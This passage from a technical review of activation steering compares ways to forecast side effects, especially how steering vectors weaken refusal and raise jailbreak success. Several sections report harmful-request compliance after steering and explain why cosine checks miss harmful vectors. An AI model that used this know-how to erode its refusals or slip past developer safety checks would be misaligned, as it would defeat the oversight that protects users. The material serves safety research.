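| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.82 | +0.15 | −0.94 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.97 |
| Gemma-7B | −0.92 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.96 | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.96 |

All but one of these correlations are very strong. Each is based on only nine vectors, but the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.92 still runs from about −0.66 to −0.98. The cosines also fell into two groups, one for vectors pointing towards refusal and one for vectors pointing away from it. The results therefore show that the check can separate clear cases, but they provide less evidence about vectors with cosines near zero.

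Ong and colleagues tested 46 to 51 directions per model and found no positive correlation between a direction's refusal cosine and its measured effect on refusal strictness. The correlation would be positive if the cosine predicted the effect, but it was −0.22 in Gemma-3-4B, −0.13 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. The upper ends of the 95% intervals were between +0.06 and +0.19, which rules out a moderately useful predictor but not a weak one.

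Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. But they measured refusal quite differently. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests. Ong and colleagues averaged refusal strictness over six prompt sets, five of which gave the model little reason to refuse, and their judge also counted heavy caveats. A vector could make a jailbreak succeed more often and hardly change that average. Repeating the comparison on the borderline-harmful prompts alone would help settle the question.

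Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, also found that steering can weaken refusal even when the steering vector has a small cosine with the refusal direction. Out of 1,000 sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, they took the 30 that most often led the model to answer harmful requests. The average cosine between these features' directions and the refusal direction was 0.027. Steering with the most harmful feature made the model answer 35 of 100 such requests, though its cosine was only 0.005. Two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the harmful features were about as aligned with refusal as random vectors would be.

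Ong and colleagues cite *The Rogue Scalpel* as an example of using cosine checks, but that paper rejects alignment with the refusal direction as the explanation for its results. It didn't compare these 30 features with harmless ones, so it can't show whether the cosine is predictive across features in general. Still, a developer who approved every vector with a cosine near zero would have approved some of the worst ones.

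### What happens when the overlap is removed

When Li and colleagues removed the overlap with the refusal direction from steering vectors, the average change in jailbreak success, whether up or down, shrank by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. Yet the cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction had explained over 85% of the variation under prefix injection in the larger models. The cosine may therefore be a good marker of whatever weakens refusal, even if the overlap it measures is not the main cause.

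One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that refusal depends on several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Li and Kasneci later had much more success by learning which direction to remove, which suggests that the harmful part of a vector often lies outside the usual refusal direction. Removing more than one learned direction improved safety little further, though. In a test with a power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by another 2 percentage points but more than halved the intended effect. Removing four or eight gave no more protection than removing one.

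The other explanation is that later layers restore the overlap, even if the vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction at the layer where the developer adds it. A cosine computed at that layer can't detect this, so a forecast would have to track the edit's effect through later layers.

### Following the edit through the model

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects by combining a steering direction with a map of how activations change between layers and a probe to detect each behaviour. They learn the map and the probes from ordinary text.

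They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses per model and recorded the activations at the layer where they would later steer and at another layer four or five layers further on. The judge scored every response on the 67 behaviours. They then made each forecast in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear probe r for each target behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer.
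2. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Multiplying a steering direction v by W estimates what the edit will look like when it reaches the later layer.
3. They took the dot product of the result with the probe:

forecast = (Wv)·r

Steering is expected to raise the target behaviour if the forecast is positive and lower it if the forecast is negative. Sorting the forecasts by size shows which behaviours are most likely to change.

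Suppose v = (1, 0) is a direction for thoroughness and r = (0.2, 0.8) is the probe for format adherence. Without W, the forecast would be

1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = +0.20

so format adherence should improve. But suppose that the intervening layers turn v into Wv = (0.6, −0.5). The forecast becomes

0.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.28

and format adherence should get worse. The original direction had no second component, but the layers in between created a negative one, and the probe gives that component the most weight.

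The forecast can also depend on which behavior in a pair is steered. To predict how steering toward format adherence affects thoroughness, a developer would use the steering direction for format adherence and the probe for thoroughness. If these are (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.1), and W maps the first to (0.3, 0.9), the forecast is 0.15 + 0.09 = +0.24. In this example, steering toward thoroughness is predicted to harm format adherence, while steering toward format adherence is predicted to improve thoroughness. The two steering directions are perpendicular, so a forecast based on their cosine would show no effect in either case.

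Using probes for the targets also lets the forecast cover behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because a probe only has to detect a behaviour. The forecast therefore avoids the problem with authority directions that detect authority on a new task but don't control how the model responds to it.

The map is a linear approximation of nonlinear layers. It was fitted to how activations at the two layers vary together in ordinary text, and steered activations may not follow the same pattern. On new activations, it explained 88% of the variance at the later layer in Gemma-3-4B, 92% in Gemma-3-12B and 52% in Qwen.

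### How well the forecasts ranked side effects

To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out one steered behaviour at a time and forecast its whole row of the matrix. They also held out each measured behaviour and forecast its column. They compared forecasts with measurements by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if there is no relationship. The test covered the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably. In each cell of the table, the first number is for new steering directions and the second for new target behaviours:

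| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the two directions | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Probe without the map, v·r | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Probe with the map, (Wv)·r | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.37 |
| Probe applied to real steered activations | 0.33 / 0.27 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
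| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

The full method did better than the ordinary cosine in all six comparisons, and significantly better in five. But its correlations were still low, at 0.27 to 0.39. Given two possible side effects of the same direction, the forecast ranked them correctly 58 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measurement noise can't explain the low correlations, because a perfect forecast could have reached about 0.8 to 0.9. When Ong and colleagues included all 67 behaviours, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

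The probes seem to be the main weakness. When the researchers steered the model and applied the same probes to the resulting activations, the rankings clearly improved only in Gemma-3-12B. A probe learned from ordinary text may rely on signs of a behaviour that steering doesn't change in the usual way. Probes refitted to measured side effects did much better, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.70 for new steering directions, but a developer can fit them only after steering the model many times.

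A developer who already has a cross-effect matrix for a model can predict a new direction's side effects better by copying those measured for the most similar direction than by using the forecast. Copying gave rank correlations of about 0.5. The forecast is most useful for models that nobody has measured.

The map's reported accuracy is slightly optimistic for a developer starting from scratch. Ong and colleagues tuned its penalty on large weights by testing which value best predicted the measured side effects of behaviours that were not held out, and such a developer wouldn't have those measurements. With a fixed penalty, the correlations for new directions were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35, compared with 0.35, 0.39 and 0.35 with tuning. The researchers introduced the tuning after the fixed version had done worse than the simpler probe in Gemma-3-12B.

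### Signs are easier to forecast than sizes

The forecasts were more useful for predicting whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Among the top tenth of forecasts by size, 68% had the right sign in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

For predicting signs, the new method compares less favourably with the ordinary cosine than the rank correlations suggest. The top tenth of predictions based on the cosine had the right sign 66, 75 and 67% of the time, and the differences from the new method were within the margin of error. The new method's only demonstrated advantage for signs is therefore that it can make predictions for behaviours without a valid steering direction, where the cosine can't be used.

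A developer who checked only the strongest forecasts would also miss most of the large side effects. The top tenth of forecasts included 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, and the forecast sign was right for at least 90% of those. Checking the top half would have caught 62 to 69% of the largest effects, with the right sign for 85 to 88% of those, but the developer would then be testing half the behaviours.

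The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected. Some behaviours, such as giving examples, changed under many steering directions, while others hardly changed. The affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour alone explained 5 to 15%.

Picking the five behaviours that other directions changed most on average identified large effects better than the forecast did. These picks were among the largest effects 54% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 44% in Gemma-3-12B and 42% in Qwen, compared with 25%, 34% and 26% for the forecast. Ranking behaviours this way also requires a measured matrix, but only once per model. A developer could then use the ranking to decide which behaviours to test for each new direction, and the forecast to predict which way they will move.

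The method can also rank steering directions by their average side effect. The length of Wv had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with that average. Some of this correlation came from differences in steering strength. When Ong and colleagues controlled for strength, it fell to 0.60 in Gemma-3-12B, 0.56 in Qwen, and a statistically uncertain 0.27 in Gemma-3-4B.

The evidence is even weaker for refusal and related behaviours. On the four core safety behaviours, the forecast's rank correlation was 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen, and a ranking of four items is very noisy. On a broader set of ten safety behaviours, the correlation was 0.11 and 0.07, worse than predicting from each behaviour's average response to other directions.

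### Damage that the forecast leaves out

Ong and colleagues can't forecast loss of fluency because they excluded the steering strengths that caused it before they measured anything else. This was a sensible way to keep broken text from distorting the other scores, but it means their forecasts don't cover the higher strengths a developer might use to get a stronger effect. The exclusion also depended largely on perplexity, an unreliable measure of fluency, so some awkward text may have passed.

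The limits weren't fully enforced either. Three directions in Gemma-3-4B, including the one for context faithfulness, were applied at 2.5 times the highest strength that proved safe in later tests, though they contributed only about 3% of the model's total side effects.

A straight-line slope can also hide damage that occurs when steering in both directions. Suppose a score is 3.0 without steering and falls to 2.0 at both the lowest and the highest strength. The average slope is zero, so the cross-effect matrix shows no side effect. Ong and colleagues checked only the significant effects for curvature and found it in 12 to 23% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance. A perfectly symmetric loss would not have been significant, so this check would have missed it.

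Steering can reduce both accuracy and safety whether a vector is added or subtracted. With three of the vectors that Li and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B lost between 4 and 9 points on MMLU in each direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and Kasneci found that steering raised the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that automatically rewrites jailbreak prompts, by about 13 points in one direction and 14 in the other. Neither the cosine nor (Wv)·r can predict a loss in both directions, because reversing v always reverses the prediction.

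The forecast ranks side effects but doesn't estimate their size. It may rank format adherence above evidence-boundedness, but a developer can't tell from this whether either will change by a tenth of a point or a whole point. The method also depends on the judge twice, because the judge's scores are used both to train the probes and to check the forecast. If the judge scores long answers as careful even when they aren't, a forecast could match the judge's scores and still mislead a user.

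Human ratings gave only limited support for the judge. One of the researchers rated at least 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. Only four behaviours met the rank correlation of 0.70 that Ong and colleagues had set as the standard for agreement: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30. The strong agreement between the two judge models shows that they apply the descriptions consistently, but for most of the behaviours tested it doesn't show that people would agree with them.

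### Predicting whether steering will work

Researchers have separately studied how to predict whether a direction will have its intended effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, introduced the Linear Accessibility Profile, which identifies the concepts and layers where difference-of-means steering is likely to work. The profile provides little information about which other behaviours will change.

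The profile uses the step that converts the residual stream into token probabilities after the last layer. Billa applies this step to activations at earlier layers and checks whether the correct answer is already the most likely token. For example, the prompt "The opposite of hot is" counts as a success at layer 20 if "cold" is the most likely token there. A layer's linear accessibility is the share of prompts that succeed at that layer. This requires no training because the model already contains the conversion step.

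The reasoning is that steering can only raise the probability of an answer if the added direction points towards that answer in the form the model uses for its output. A concept may be present in the activations in another form that a small neural network can read, but then a simple steering vector has little effect. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, accessibility was zero up to layer 15 for all five main types of task, although the neural network could recover many answers from those layers. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on these tasks, but steering at later layers did have an effect.

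In five models, the highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. The continent of a country had an accessibility of about 0.7 and was easy to steer. Whether a number is odd or even had an accessibility below 0.05, and steering had little effect on it. These concepts had carefully matched prompts and answers, and across more varied tasks the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The main tests also used one-token answers, so it isn't clear how well the accessibility profile would predict steering of refusal or of the format of a long response.

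Billa included one measure of side effects, the KL divergence that steering caused on 50 unrelated prompts. The paper defines steering efficiency as the intended effect divided by this divergence, and accessibility correlated with efficiency in three models (rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65). But efficiency rises with the intended effect, which accessibility already predicts, so this correlation could arise even if accessibility did not predict side effects. Suppose steering causes a divergence of 0.1 on unrelated prompts for each of two concepts, and raises the probability of the target answer by 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other. Their efficiencies are 6 and 1, although their side effects are equally large.
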